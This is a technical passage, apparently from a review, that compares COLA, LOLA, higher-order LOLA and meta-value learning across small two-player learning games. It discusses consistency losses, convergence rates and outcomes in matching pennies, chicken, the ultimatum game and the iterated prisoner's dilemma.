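| Look-ahead rate α | LOLA | Second-order LOLA | Fourth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
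| 10 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

At α = 10, LOLA becomes less consistent with each increase in order, and COLA's consistency loss is 30 times lower than plain LOLA's. At α = 1, higher-order LOLA is far more consistent than COLA, and at α = 0.5, even plain LOLA is more consistent than COLA.

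Higher-order LOLA computes its step exactly, so its error comes from stopping after a finite number of orders. When α is small, the error at order n is proportional to α²ⁿ⁺² on the scale used in the table, so halving α should divide the loss by 16 for LOLA, 64 for the second order and about 1,000 for the fourth. The measured losses fall by factors of about 18, 100 and 800 from α = 1 to α = 0.5.

COLA's error comes from fitting a network, so it does not vanish as α shrinks. When α is very small, the consistent step is almost the same as the naive step. LOLA calculates the naive part directly from the losses, while COLA's network must learn it from samples. The remaining loss of 2 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 0.01 is therefore essentially the network's error in reproducing an ordinary gradient.

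The rate at which higher orders stop helping depends on the game. The next table compares LOLA with the highest order tested, which is the sixth in the Balduzzi and Tandem games and the fourth elsewhere. (In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve.)

| Game | Highest order is more consistent than LOLA at | Highest order is less consistent than LOLA at | COLA's loss at these two rates |
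|---|---|---|---|
| Balduzzi | 0.05 | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻¹³, 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Chicken | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06, 0.70 |
| Tandem | 0.3 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ultimatum | 0.7 | 1.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 1 | 0.16, 1.06 |

The threshold is lower when the players interact more strongly, as in the Balduzzi game. Its losses are x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy, so the players interact in the same way as in the Hamiltonian game but ten times as strongly. Applying the LOLA operator twice multiplies the distance from the consistent pair by −200α², compared with −2α² in the Hamiltonian game. The threshold is therefore ten times lower, at about 0.071. The paper puts it at around 0.02, although its figures still improve with order at 0.05. Chicken also has a low threshold, probably because each player loses 100 units in a crash,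 which makes the gradients steep.

Of the three methods, only COLA comes close to consistency above the threshold. At α = 0.9 in the Balduzzi game, the loss is about 2 × 10⁶ for LOLA, 4 × 10¹⁷ for sixth-order LOLA, and 5 × 10⁻¹³ for COLA.

### Do the methods find the same updates?

Two update functions could both have low consistency losses and still be different, since the equations can have several solutions. Willi and colleagues therefore also compared the directions of the updates, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. These are COLA's average similarities to LOLA and its higher orders:

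| Game and look-ahead rate | LOLA | Lower of the two higher orders | Highest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tandem, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Tandem, 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Matching pennies, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching pennies, 10 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma, 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

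Where higher-order LOLA converges, COLA finds nearly the same updates. This is good evidence that COLA's networks have learned the intended update functions, because higher-order LOLA computes its updates in an entirely different way. Above the threshold, COLA's updates are usually less similar to those of higher-order LOLA, as expected when the higher orders diverge.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of a step, which explains the apparent exception in the Tandem game at α = 1. At s = 0, the convergent consistent pair moves each parameter by 1, LOLA moves it by 6, and sixth-order LOLA moves it by 254. The cosine is high because all three steps have the same sign.

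This row suggests that COLA found the consistent pair in which the players converge. The other pair that Willi and colleagues derived, in which the players diverge, would have had a similarity of −0.75 to LOLA. The measured similarity is 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over ten training runs, so apparently none of the runs found the divergent pair. A likely reason is that freshly initialised networks output steps close to zero, and the convergent pair's steps are closer to zero than the divergent pair's.

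COLA also finds similar solutions across training runs. Over five runs, the average similarity between its solutions was 1.00 in the Tandem game at α = 0.1 and 0.98 at α = 1. In matching pennies, it was 0.99 at α = 0.5 and 0.97 at α = 10.

The evidence is weaker for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. There, COLA's similarity to LOLA hardly varies between runs, and Willi and colleagues infer from this that the runs agree. But the cosine similarity is 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees, so two solutions that far from LOLA could be up to 86 degrees apart.

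### The weak spot

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is the game that made LOLA famous, and it is where COLA is least consistent. Willi and colleagues measured these losses over 250 random parameter pairs:

| Look-ahead rate α | LOLA | Second-order LOLA | Fourth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.56 | 21.16 | 381.21 | 1.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.00000009 | 0.16 |

At α = 1, COLA's loss is about one-twentieth of the best alternative's, though still far from zero. At α = 0.03, its loss is 80 times LOLA's, so COLA is much less consistent than LOLA there, even though it was designed to correct LOLA's inconsistency. The loss measures squared gaps, so COLA's typical error at this α is about nine times LOLA's.

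The direction of the updates indicates roughly how large this error is. At α = 0.03, fourth-order LOLA is almost perfectly consistent, and COLA's updates have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its updates, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. That difference in direction alone amounts to an error of roughly a quarter of the step's length.

At low rates, the same reversal occurs in matching pennies and the ultimatum game, but COLA's losses there are only a few millionths. The prisoner's dilemma is probably harder because each player has five parameters, so the networks must learn functions of ten inputs rather than two. The expected loss of an indefinitely repeated game can also change sharply when a policy changes slightly.

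Having the networks learn only a correction to the naive step might help, because they would not have to reproduce the ordinary gradient. Training would still need only second derivatives. Willi and colleagues leave the search for more consistent solutions to future work.

The failure at α = 0.03 has little practical effect, because all the methods lead to mutual defection there. The loss of 1.06 at α = 1 matters more, because COLA's players do well at that rate with update functions that are only roughly consistent. Their success therefore doesn't clearly show what exact consistency would achieve.

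### What a low average loss leaves open

Consistency must hold at every parameter pair, but the consistency loss is an average over a sample of pairs. A network can therefore have a low average loss and still be badly wrong in a small part of the region, and the players' parameters may be in that part for much of training.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the average loss barely measures the COLA network's accuracy where LOLA and the other baseline learners start. Willi and colleagues draw these learners' initial parameters with a standard deviation of 1, so about 95 per cent of the values lie between −2 and 2. COLA's training samples are drawn uniformly between −7 and 7 in all ten dimensions, so only about 4 in a million have all ten parameters between −2 and 2. The network can still generalise to this region from samples further away, but the average loss is not a good test of whether it does.

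Players can also leave the training region. In the Hamiltonian and Balduzzi games, the networks train on parameters between −1 and 1, but the players' starting parameters again have a standard deviation of 1. If they come from a normal distribution, more than half of the starting pairs lie outside the region. In the Tandem game at α = 1, players following the convergent consistent pair stop on the line x + y = 2, which touches the training square only at the corner (1, 1). A network that has learned the exact linear solution everywhere will still be accurate outside the region, but the reported losses do not test this because they are computed on the same region as the training samples.

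A high loss is also hard to interpret. In chicken, COLA's loss is 0.06 at α = 0.05, rises to 0.70 at α = 0.1, and falls to 0.03 at α = 0.5 and 0.01 at α = 1. Willi and colleagues note that consistent solutions seem harder to find around 0.05 and 0.1, but don't explain why. The network may fit badly at those rates, or there may be no consistent pair nearby, as happens at one particular rate when both players have the loss xy. The consistency loss alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

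### What COLA needs, and why it is hard to scale

Training requires both players' loss functions, which must be differentiable throughout the region. After training, the players must see each other's exact parameters at every update, because the networks take them as inputs. Lee and colleagues list COLA among the methods that need the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. COLA needs the payoffs only during training. The learning rule is a stronger requirement, because f₁ is a correct response only to a player that uses the matching f₂.

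These demands are modest in a game with two or ten parameters in total, but much harder to meet when the players' policies are neural networks. If each policy had 10,000 weights, an update network would need 20,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, and a single layer connecting them directly would have 200 million weights. Sampling would be an even greater problem. Uniformly random weights almost never produce a competent policy, so COLA would train almost entirely on policies that the players would never use. A practical version would have to sample from the parameters that players actually reach, but these depend on the update functions it is learning.

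The equations extend easily to more players, with each player responding to the predicted steps of all the others, but every network would then need every player's parameters as input. Willi and colleagues tested only two-player games and left larger groups, generative adversarial networks and deep reinforcement learning to future work. Willi's doctoral thesis, *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (2026), presents COLA as the answer to inconsistency but uses a different method, Shaper, for games with long horizons and many dimensions.

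## Games where consistency changes the outcome

Willi and colleagues trained pairs of COLA players in several small games and compared them with pairs using LOLA, higher-order LOLA, stable opponent shaping (SOS) or competitive gradient descent (CGD). COLA's players converged at look-ahead rates where LOLA's did not, and in some games they reached fairer or higher-reward outcomes.

These gains appeared only at high look-ahead rates, which makes them hard to interpret. In these experiments, the look-ahead rate α is both the step size a player expects the other to use and the step size it uses itself. Raising α therefore changes how players behave whether or not their predictions are right, so it is fairest to compare different rules at the same α.

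### The Hamiltonian and Balduzzi games

To derive the linear consistent pair for the Hamiltonian game, with losses xy and −xy, write f₁ = ax + by + c and f₂ = dx + ey + k. Substituting these into the right-hand sides of the game's consistency equations gives

f₁ = −α [2dx + (1 + e)y + k]  and  f₂ = α [(1 + a)x + 2by + c].

The coefficients on the two sides must match. For x, this means a = −2αd and d = α(1 + a), so a = −2α²/(1 + 2α²). For y, it means b = −α(1 + e) and e = 2αb, so b = −α/(1 + 2α²). The constants must satisfy c = −αk and k = αc, which is possible only if both are zero. There is therefore exactly one linear consistent pair. It takes the players from (x, y) to

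( x − αy, y + αx ) / (1 + 2α²).

The numerators are the point that two naive learners would reach. Consistent players land on the line between that point and the equilibrium at the origin, closer to the origin by a factor of 1 + 2α². Each update multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)². For LOLA, the multiplier is 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴. A multiplier below 1 means that the players converge:

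| Look-ahead rate α | Naive | LOLA | CGD | Consistent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 5 | 53 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

At α = 1, each update doubles the squared distance from the equilibrium for LOLA players and reduces it to 2/9 of its previous value for consistent players. Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS both diverge whenever α is above 1, while consistent players converge at every positive α, and faster as α rises. LOLA already diverges once α exceeds √3/2 (about 0.87).

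At low rates, consistency has no advantage in this game. LOLA converges slightly faster than the consistent pair whenever α is below about 0.62.

In the experiments, COLA converged considerably faster than the other methods, but its fast runs used α = 0.9, while the other methods used only α = 0.1. Algebraically, LOLA and the consistent pair are almost equally fast at 0.1. The Balduzzi game, where the players interact ten times as strongly, has the same pattern. At α = 0.01, both rules multiply the squared distance by about 0.95, but at 0.1 the consistent pair multiplies it by 0.18 and LOLA by 2.02.

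LOLA's divergence at high rates also depends on using one number for two purposes. Suppose LOLA players take steps of size δ but assume that the other's step size is η. In the Hamiltonian game, the multiplier becomes

(1 − 2δη)² + δ².

With δ = 0.1 and η = 5, this is 0.01, far better than the consistent pair's 0.22 at α = 1. These LOLA players are wrong about each other's rule and step size, but they converge very quickly because the large η pulls them strongly towards the origin and the small δ stops them from overshooting it. Consistent players cannot set the two numbers separately, because they have to predict the step the other really takes. So consistency makes large values of α safe in this game, but a LOLA player can get the same benefit by tuning its step size.

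### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. At a look-ahead rate of 10, Willi and colleagues found that LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than at lower rates.

The Hamiltonian game explains most of this. When a player's log-odds of heads, θ, is small, the probability of heads minus the probability of tails is about θ/2. Near the equilibrium, the losses are therefore about −θ₁θ₂/4 and θ₁θ₂/4. This is the Hamiltonian game with the roles swapped and the losses a quarter as large, so a rate of 10 here has the same effect as a rate of 2.5 there. At that rate, LOLA multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 138, while the consistent pair multiplies it by 0.04.

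SOS has the same problem. Close to a fixed point, it turns off nearly all of its shaping and behaves like LookAhead, which multiplies the squared distance by about 34 at this learning rate. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges near stable fixed points only when α is small enough, and α = 10 is too large for this game.

Under the same approximation, the threshold for higher-order LOLA is 4/√2, or about 2.8, compared with 1/√2 in the Hamiltonian game. This fits the measured consistency losses, which fall as the order increases when the rate is 1 and rise when the rate is 5.

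Willi and colleagues also used this game to test consistency more directly. Keeping α at 10, they compared LOLA, several higher-order versions of it, and two versions of COLA, one trained a hundred times longer than the other. For each rule, they measured the consistency loss and how much the players' losses varied during learning. More consistent rules tended to produce steadier learning. The two versions of COLA are especially informative because they share a rate and a network design and differ mainly in how closely they satisfy the consistency equations.

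The benefit in matching pennies is stability, since the game is zero-sum and no outcome is better for both players than another. CGD, which does no shaping, should also be stable near the equilibrium, because its multiplier at an equivalent rate of 2.5 is 0.14.

### The ultimatum game

In the version of the ultimatum game that Willi and colleagues took from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, the proposer has $10 and can offer a fair split of $5 each or an unfair one that leaves $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair offer. If it refuses an unfair one, both get nothing. Writing p for the probability of a fair offer and q for the probability of accepting an unfair one, the expected payoffs are

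5p + 8(1 − p)q for the proposer and 5p + 2(1 − p)q for the responder.

A naive responder always becomes more willing to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. Once q passes 5/8, a naive proposer earns more from unfair offers, and the players settle on the unfair split. A responder that shapes the proposer has a reason to refuse, because refusing makes fair offers more attractive to the proposer, even though it costs the responder $2 now.

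Willi and colleagues plot results at look-ahead rates of 0.2 and 5. At the lower rate, every method ended with the unfair split. At the higher rate, only COLA reached the fair split consistently.

If both probabilities start at one half, the Taylor LOLA update makes the responder less willing to accept only when the look-ahead rate α is above about 0.47. Below that, the immediate $2 outweighs the effect on the proposer. In "Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents", LOLA responders with a look-ahead rate of 1 moved towards refusal from some starting points, but SOS responders never did. In that paper's version of SOS, each player scales down its own shaping term until its update agrees in direction with LookAhead. A responder has only one parameter, and LookAhead always pushes it towards acceptance, so SOS must do the same.

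A high rate is not enough for LOLA, however, because the proposer is also shaping. It expects the responder to become more accepting if it makes more unfair offers. Working through exact LOLA at α = 5 shows that the starting point can decide the result:

| | Start | After one update | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: fair offers | 50% | 2% | Rise towards 100% |
| First case: unfair offers accepted | 50% | 0.03% | Stay near zero |
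| Second case: fair offers | 27% | 2% | Fall further |
| Second case: unfair offers accepted | 73% | 37% | 84% after the next update, then higher |

In both cases, the proposer first moves towards unfair offers and the responder towards refusal. In the first case, the responder moves so far that it keeps refusing, and the proposer has to move back towards fair offers. In the second, the responder is still undecided when the proposer has become almost certain to make an unfair offer. Changing a log-odds parameter that far from zero has little effect on the probability, so further refusals would barely change the proposer's next offer, and the responder goes back to accepting.

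Levi and colleagues describe the same conflict as one between two Stackelberg leaders. A proposer who leads makes unfair offers and expects the responder to accept them, while a responder who leads refuses unfair offers and expects fair ones. If both lead, the proposer makes only unfair offers, the responder refuses them all, and neither earns anything.

COLA seems to avoid this dependence on the starting point while using the same α as the other methods, so the ultimatum game is some of the best evidence that consistency itself helps. Willi and colleagues also link fourth-order LOLA's unreliable results to its updates, which vary sharply around even odds. COLA's updates are much smoother there.

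The players' total payoff is $10 under either split, but the fair split moves $3 from the proposer to the responder. A proposer that could choose its learning rule would therefore have no selfish reason to prefer COLA to a rule that ends in the unfair split.

### Chicken

In chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. Willi and colleagues found that at a high look-ahead rate, Taylor LOLA and SOS crash, while COLA, higher-order LOLA, CGD and exact LOLA swerve.

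Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 drive straight. Player 1's loss is

L₁ = q − p + 100pq,

so driving straight pays only if the other player does so less than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that p and q both start at one half and α is 0.5, one of the two rates in the experiment. The first update changes each player's log-odds of driving straight as follows:

| Rule | First change in log-odds of driving straight |
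|---|---|
| Naive | −6.1 |
| CGD | −1.5 |
| Exact LOLA | +0.3 |
| LookAhead (Taylor version) | +13 |
| Taylor LOLA and SOS | +33 |

After a change of +33, both players are practically certain to drive straight. Small changes in the log-odds now barely affect their probabilities, so the gradients are close to zero and the players stay there, losing 100 each.

This step is so large because of the Taylor approximation. Player 1 correctly predicts that a naive player 2 would lower its log-odds by 6.1, which would make player 2 almost certain to swerve. But Taylor LOLA estimates the benefit by extending the current slope of L₁ along player 2's whole step. This gives an estimated loss of about −53, although the best possible loss in this game is −1. Exact LOLA evaluates the loss at the predicted point and gets about −0.4, which gives player 1 much less incentive to take a large step.

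SOS takes the same first step as Taylor LOLA because it reduces the shaping term only when that term opposes LookAhead, and here both favour driving straight. LookAhead does so because it predicts that the other player will swerve. "Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents" had already found this failure in a milder form of chicken, where each player loses 30 in a crash and the players can respond to predictions of each other's actions. At high look-ahead rates, the first-order versions of LOLA and SOS ended in crashes, but the exact versions behaved very differently.

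The approximation only partly explains the crashes. Levi and colleagues used the same payoffs as Willi and colleagues and found that exact LOLA crashes too. The players in Levi and colleagues' experiment had a step size of 0.1 and a look-ahead rate of 25. When two players are each 99 per cent likely to drive straight, a look-ahead rate of 25 leads each to predict that the other will almost certainly swerve after one naive step. At a rate of 0.5, each predicts that the other will still drive straight about 98 per cent of the time, so it shifts back towards swerving. Exact LOLA can therefore recover from a near-crash at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

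Levi and colleagues trace the crash to both players acting as leaders. A leader in chicken does best by committing to drive straight, because the other player's best reply is to swerve. So both drive straight, each expecting to gain 1, and both lose 100. As in the Tandem game, the researchers' remedy changes the players' objectives, not their predictions. When both players try to raise the lower of the two payoffs, each swerves about 99 per cent of the time and loses only 0.011 on average. Levi and colleagues also let exact LOLA players learn over several episodes whether to raise their own payoff, raise the lower one or narrow the gap between the two. The players chose to raise their own payoff against a naive learner, but abandoned that objective against each other and avoided the crash.

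The consistency losses do not predict which learning rules crash either. At α = 0.5, SOS has a loss of 475 and crashes. LOLA has a loss of 643, CGD 2,330 and fourth-order LOLA 4,320, yet exact LOLA, CGD and fourth-order LOLA all swerve. COLA also swerves, with a loss of only 0.03, but three much less consistent rules do the same, so there is little reason to credit consistency.

LOLA's results in the repeated version of chicken also vary widely. Lu and colleagues measured an average return of −85.96 when two LOLA learners played each other, so the learners crashed most of the time. *Meta-Value Learning* reports an average of −1.64 for the same pairing, but it used a learning rate 25 times lower than the one it lists for Lu and colleagues' code, which may account for much of the gap. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament, a crash gave a reward of zero, but a version of LOLA that estimates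 the other player's policy from its actions still did worse against itself than naive learners did. It scored 0.52 and the naive learners scored 0.85, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every method defects at α = 0.03. Willi and colleagues found that at α = 1, COLA's players came close to the lowest possible total loss. Exact LOLA, Taylor LOLA and SOS also cooperated at this rate, using tit-for-tat, while CGD defected and higher-order LOLA diverged and ended with high losses.

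According to the paper's introduction, COLA does not find tit-for-tat, whereas LOLA does. The results section describes COLA's strategy as similar to tit-for-tat but noisier. These statements are compatible if COLA's policies reward cooperation and punish defection, but less reliably than tit-for-tat does.

The low total loss means that most of the noise must be in the players' replies to defection. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each give the wrong reply 5 per cent of the time. One mistaken defection sets off a chain of retaliation, and over the discounted game each player's average loss rises from 1 to about 1.35. Even an error rate of 1 per cent raises it to about 1.16. To keep their losses close to 1, COLA's players must almost always answer cooperation with cooperation, but they can be much less predictable after a defection because they rarely reach that situation.

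LOLA players do at least as well here despite their false beliefs about each other, so cooperation does not depend on consistency. COLA still has an advantage over higher-order LOLA, the other method for making LOLA's beliefs more accurate. At α = 1, COLA makes the players more consistent than LOLA does and keeps most of LOLA's cooperation, whereas fourth-order LOLA makes them less consistent and loses that cooperation.

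### The Logistic game

*Meta-Value Learning* contains a test of COLA by a different team, with its own implementation. It uses the Logistic game from Letcher's thesis, in which each player controls a single number. With σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, player 1's payoff is

−4σ(x₁)(1 − 2σ(x₂)) − [x₁²x₂² + (x₁ − x₂)²(x₁ + x₂)²] / 10,000,

and player 2's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The last term mostly stops the parameters from growing without limit.

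The game has two stable fixed points. Each player gets about −0.1 at A, near (−5, −5), and about 3.9 at B, near (5, 5). A player that moves from A to B alone gets about −4, so the players can reach B from A only by moving together. Naive learners end up at whichever point is closer to where they start.

The team started pairs of learners from a grid of points and recorded which ones ended in the quadrant that contains B:

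| Rule | Effect on the set of starting points that lead to B |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Grows slightly, and a higher α adds little |
| Second-order LOLA | Grows around the edges, but learning is unstable near the origin |
| COLA | Grows clearly around the edges and near the origin |

Third-order LOLA did much worse than second-order LOLA, so the team did not pursue it. For COLA, they trained one network for all rates α between 0 and 10, with α as an extra input. As α rose, COLA's players increasingly overshot B.

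The overshoot has the same cause as in the Tandem game. At B, each player would gain if the other raised its parameter a little, so a player that can influence the other's next step has a reason to keep raising its own. But the overshoot does much less harm here. Both payoffs rise slightly until the parameters reach about 5.3, and at (8, 8) each player gets about 3.6, far more than at A.

As in the ultimatum game, this experiment compares the methods over a range of shared rates, and COLA does better than LOLA. It also comes from people who did not develop COLA. Its main weakness is that it relies on pictures of the starting points and doesn't count how many lead to B under each rule.

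### Consistency or a high look-ahead rate?

In one experiment, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* changed the look-ahead rate of two exact LOLA learners while keeping their step size at 1. The learners repeatedly played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each could base its choice on a prediction of the other's. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 40 and the cooperator got nothing.

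The learners ended up defecting when the look-ahead rate was far below the step size. At a rate of 3, they cooperated almost every time, with an average payoff of 29.8. At 30, they cooperated less reliably and the average fell to 23.9. Their models of each other were wrong at every setting, so the look-ahead rate caused the change from defection to cooperation. The paper reports similar results for the iterated game. COLA probably defects at α = 0.03 and cooperates at α = 1 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, because the shaping term at the low rate is too weak to overcome the immediate reward for defecting.

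A high rate is useful only if the learning rule remains stable, and consistency helps keep it stable. In the Hamiltonian game, the Balduzzi game and matching pennies, consistency lets players take large steps without moving away from the equilibrium. But consistency can be credited with this result only when one number sets both the step size and the look-ahead rate. Willi and colleagues did not tune the two separately for LOLA, and the algebra for the Hamiltonian game suggests that doing so would remove much of COLA's advantage in games of this kind.

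The strongest evidence that consistency itself helps comes from the ultimatum game and the Logistic game, where COLA does better than LOLA at the same rates. But the smoothness of COLA's updates might also explain these results. LOLA calculates its updates directly from the losses, while COLA uses the output of a small neural network, which tends to vary smoothly. In the ultimatum game, matching pennies and chicken, fourth-order LOLA's updates change erratically around even odds at high rates. A smooth network could make learning more reliable just by leaving out these changes, even if its predictions of the other player were no better. Training the same kind of network to imitate LOLA would test this. If that network also reached the fair split every time, smoothness would be the better explanation.

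All of these games are also very small. Lee and colleagues' tournament included a larger game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, but the tournament did not include COLA.

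## What COLA still gets wrong, and meta-value learning

Players with consistent update functions predict each other's next step correctly, but they still make other false assumptions about learning. Willi and colleagues say consistency solves only part of LOLA's problem, and they leave the rest to future work. Meta-value learning (MeVa) addresses much of it. Its players judge their parameters by all the learning that follows, not just the next step.

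### What a consistent player still assumes

The consistency equation f₁ = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)] accounts for player 2's move but leaves player 1 where it is, although both players move. In the Tandem game, the losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. With α = 1 and a start at x = y = 0, the convergent consistent pair raises both parameters by 1. Player 1 computes its gradient as if the players would move to (0, 1), where its loss would be 1, but they arrive at (1, 1), where its loss is 2. *Meta-Value Learning* makes this objection to LOLA and several of its successors.

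Correcting this mistake alone changes little. Suppose each player has a surrogate loss Sᵢ, equal to its real loss after both players have taken a gradient step on their own surrogates:

Sᵢ(θ) = Lᵢ(θ − α(∇₁S₁, ∇₂S₂)).

Each player now accounts for its own step as well as the other's, and both predictions are right. In the Tandem game with α = 0.1, these players settle at x + y = 1.15, while COLA's consistent pair settles at 1.17. With α = 1, these players settle at 1.78 and COLA's pair at 2.

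A consistent player also makes LOLA's timing error. It differentiates through f₂ as if player 2 could react immediately to player 1's new parameters, but player 2 can only react at the next step. Letcher and colleagues arrived at LookAhead by correcting this error. Player 2's current step then depends only on the old parameters, so player 1 has nothing to differentiate through and the shaping term disappears.

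A player that looks one step ahead and models the timing of updates correctly has no reason to shape player 2's learning, because its influence first appears in player 2's next step and so first affects the losses two updates from now. LOLA and COLA include shaping in a one-step forecast only by treating that later response as immediate.

Letcher considered having players compare the predicted step with the actual one and shape less when the two differ. In a consistent pair the predicted steps are correct, so this check would never detect the mistake, which is in the derivative.

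The short horizon is a separate problem, because learning continues after the next step, and adding more steps to LOLA does not fix it. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) had pairs of LOLA agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma look ahead over up to 20 naive steps. The agents cooperated when they looked ahead only a few steps, but got low returns when they looked ahead many. To find out why, the researchers froze a policy from the 20-step runs and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy pushed the learner into cooperating on unfair terms, so the LOLA agents had learned to try to extort each other rather than simply to defect.

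Meulemans and colleagues explain this by how far the imagined learner moves from the other agent's real policy. After a few naive steps it is still close to that policy, which does not give in to extortion. After 20 steps the imagined learner does give in, so a longer forecast based on a false model can be worse than a short one.

COLA's forecast of the next step is also correct only if the other player uses the matching update function. If a consistent player meets a naive learner in the Tandem game at α = 0.1, the sum x + y settles at about 1.07. From then on, the consistent player raises x by 0.014 at every update and expects y to rise by the same amount, but y falls by 0.014. (This mistake benefits the consistent player, because the naive learner keeps lowering y.) The look-ahead rate has to match too. The equations allow a different rate for each player, but both networks would have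 to train with the right pair of rates.

### The meta-value

Tim Cooijmans, Milad Aghajohari and Aaron Courville proposed MeVa in *Meta-Value Learning*. They treat learning as a game, called the meta-game. Its state is the pair of current parameter vectors θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and a player moves by changing its own vector. After each update, a player receives the return that the current policies earn in the original game.

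Let Rᵢ = −Lᵢ be player i's return. The player's meta-value is the discounted sum of its returns over the whole course of learning:

Vᵢ(θ⁽⁰⁾) = Rᵢ(θ⁽⁰⁾) + γRᵢ(θ⁽¹⁾) + γ²Rᵢ(θ⁽²⁾) + …

Here θ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the state after t updates, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later updates count. This discount is separate from the factor of 0.96 per round inside the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A MeVa player follows the gradient of its own meta-value instead of the gradient of its return. If both players do this, everything after the first term is γ times the meta-value of the next state:

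Vᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θ) + γVᵢ(θ′),  with θ′ = θ + α(∇₁V₁, ∇₂V₂).

The paper's equation for this is V(x) = f(x) + γV(x + α∇V(x)), where f is a vector of returns to maximise, not a loss or an update function.

V appears on both sides of the equation, as f₁ and f₂ do in COLA's equations. The meta-values determine the players' steps, and those steps determine which returns the meta-values add up. When the equation holds, the players follow exactly the path used to compute V. At γ = 0, the meta-value is just the current return, and the players are naive learners.

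This removes the short horizon, lets both players move, and deals with the timing error. Player 1 wants new parameters θ₁′ that make V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) large, and it treats θ₂′ as outside its control because player 2 moves at the same time. Player 2's later steps will respond to θ₁′, and V₁ already includes the effect of those steps on player 1's returns.

To turn this aim into a gradient step, MeVa approximates V₁ as linear around the current parameters and subtracts a penalty of ‖d₁‖²/(2α) for a step d₁. The best step is then α∇₁V₁. The approximation is good only if both players take small steps. Strictly, player 1 should compute its gradient at player 2's next parameters, but MeVa uses player 2's current ones.

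### Learning a value instead of a step

Solving the equation exactly is impractical in most games, so MeVa trains a neural network V̂ to approximate the meta-value. The players start from random parameters and follow the gradients of the current V̂ for a number of updates. At each one, the network's temporal-difference error is

δᵢ = Rᵢ(θ) + γV̂ᵢ(θ′) − V̂ᵢ(θ).

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the network's estimate and one based on slightly more information, which adds the return actually received to the discounted estimate one update later. Training reduces the squared errors, and then the players restart from new parameters.

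COLA's network outputs a whole step, with one number for each of the player's parameters, while MeVa's outputs a single number per player, and the step is that number's gradient. This makes training less demanding, because COLA needs second derivatives of the losses and the basic version of MeVa needs only the returns. Sampled returns would also do less damage, because their noise averages out in the MeVa network's target, whereas COLA's squared gap would count it as inconsistency. All of MeVa's experiments nevertheless used exact returns.

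MeVa has a weakness that COLA avoids. Players use the gradient of V̂, but training fits only its values, and a function can be nearly right everywhere while its gradients are wrong. Early in training, the gradients are meaningless. For the repeated games, MeVa therefore uses the network to predict only the value from the next update onwards and adds the exact gradient of the current return, which requires first derivatives of the game.

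MeVa can also learn against a player that uses a different learning rule. Its network trains on the steps that player actually takes, so it doesn't need to assume anything about the rule. COLA has no equivalent, because it trains both update functions together.

### Results

The Logistic game is the clearest test of a longer horizon. COLA enlarged the set of starting points that lead to the better fixed point, B, but overshot B at high look-ahead rates. The MeVa experiments varied γ instead of the look-ahead rate. The set grew steadily with γ, and when γ was above 0.9, the players reached B from every starting point surveyed.

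Results in this game depend on the starting points. Letcher had found that LOLA players reached the good solution in all 300 runs, compared with 49 per cent of runs for naive learners, but those runs began with both parameters between −0.5 and 0.5. From (−1, −1), LOLA still went to the poor solution. MeVa's result covers a much larger area of starting points.

The team then tested MeVa in three repeated games with γ = 0.95, training ten networks for each kind of opponent. The table gives average returns per round, with the opponent's return in brackets:

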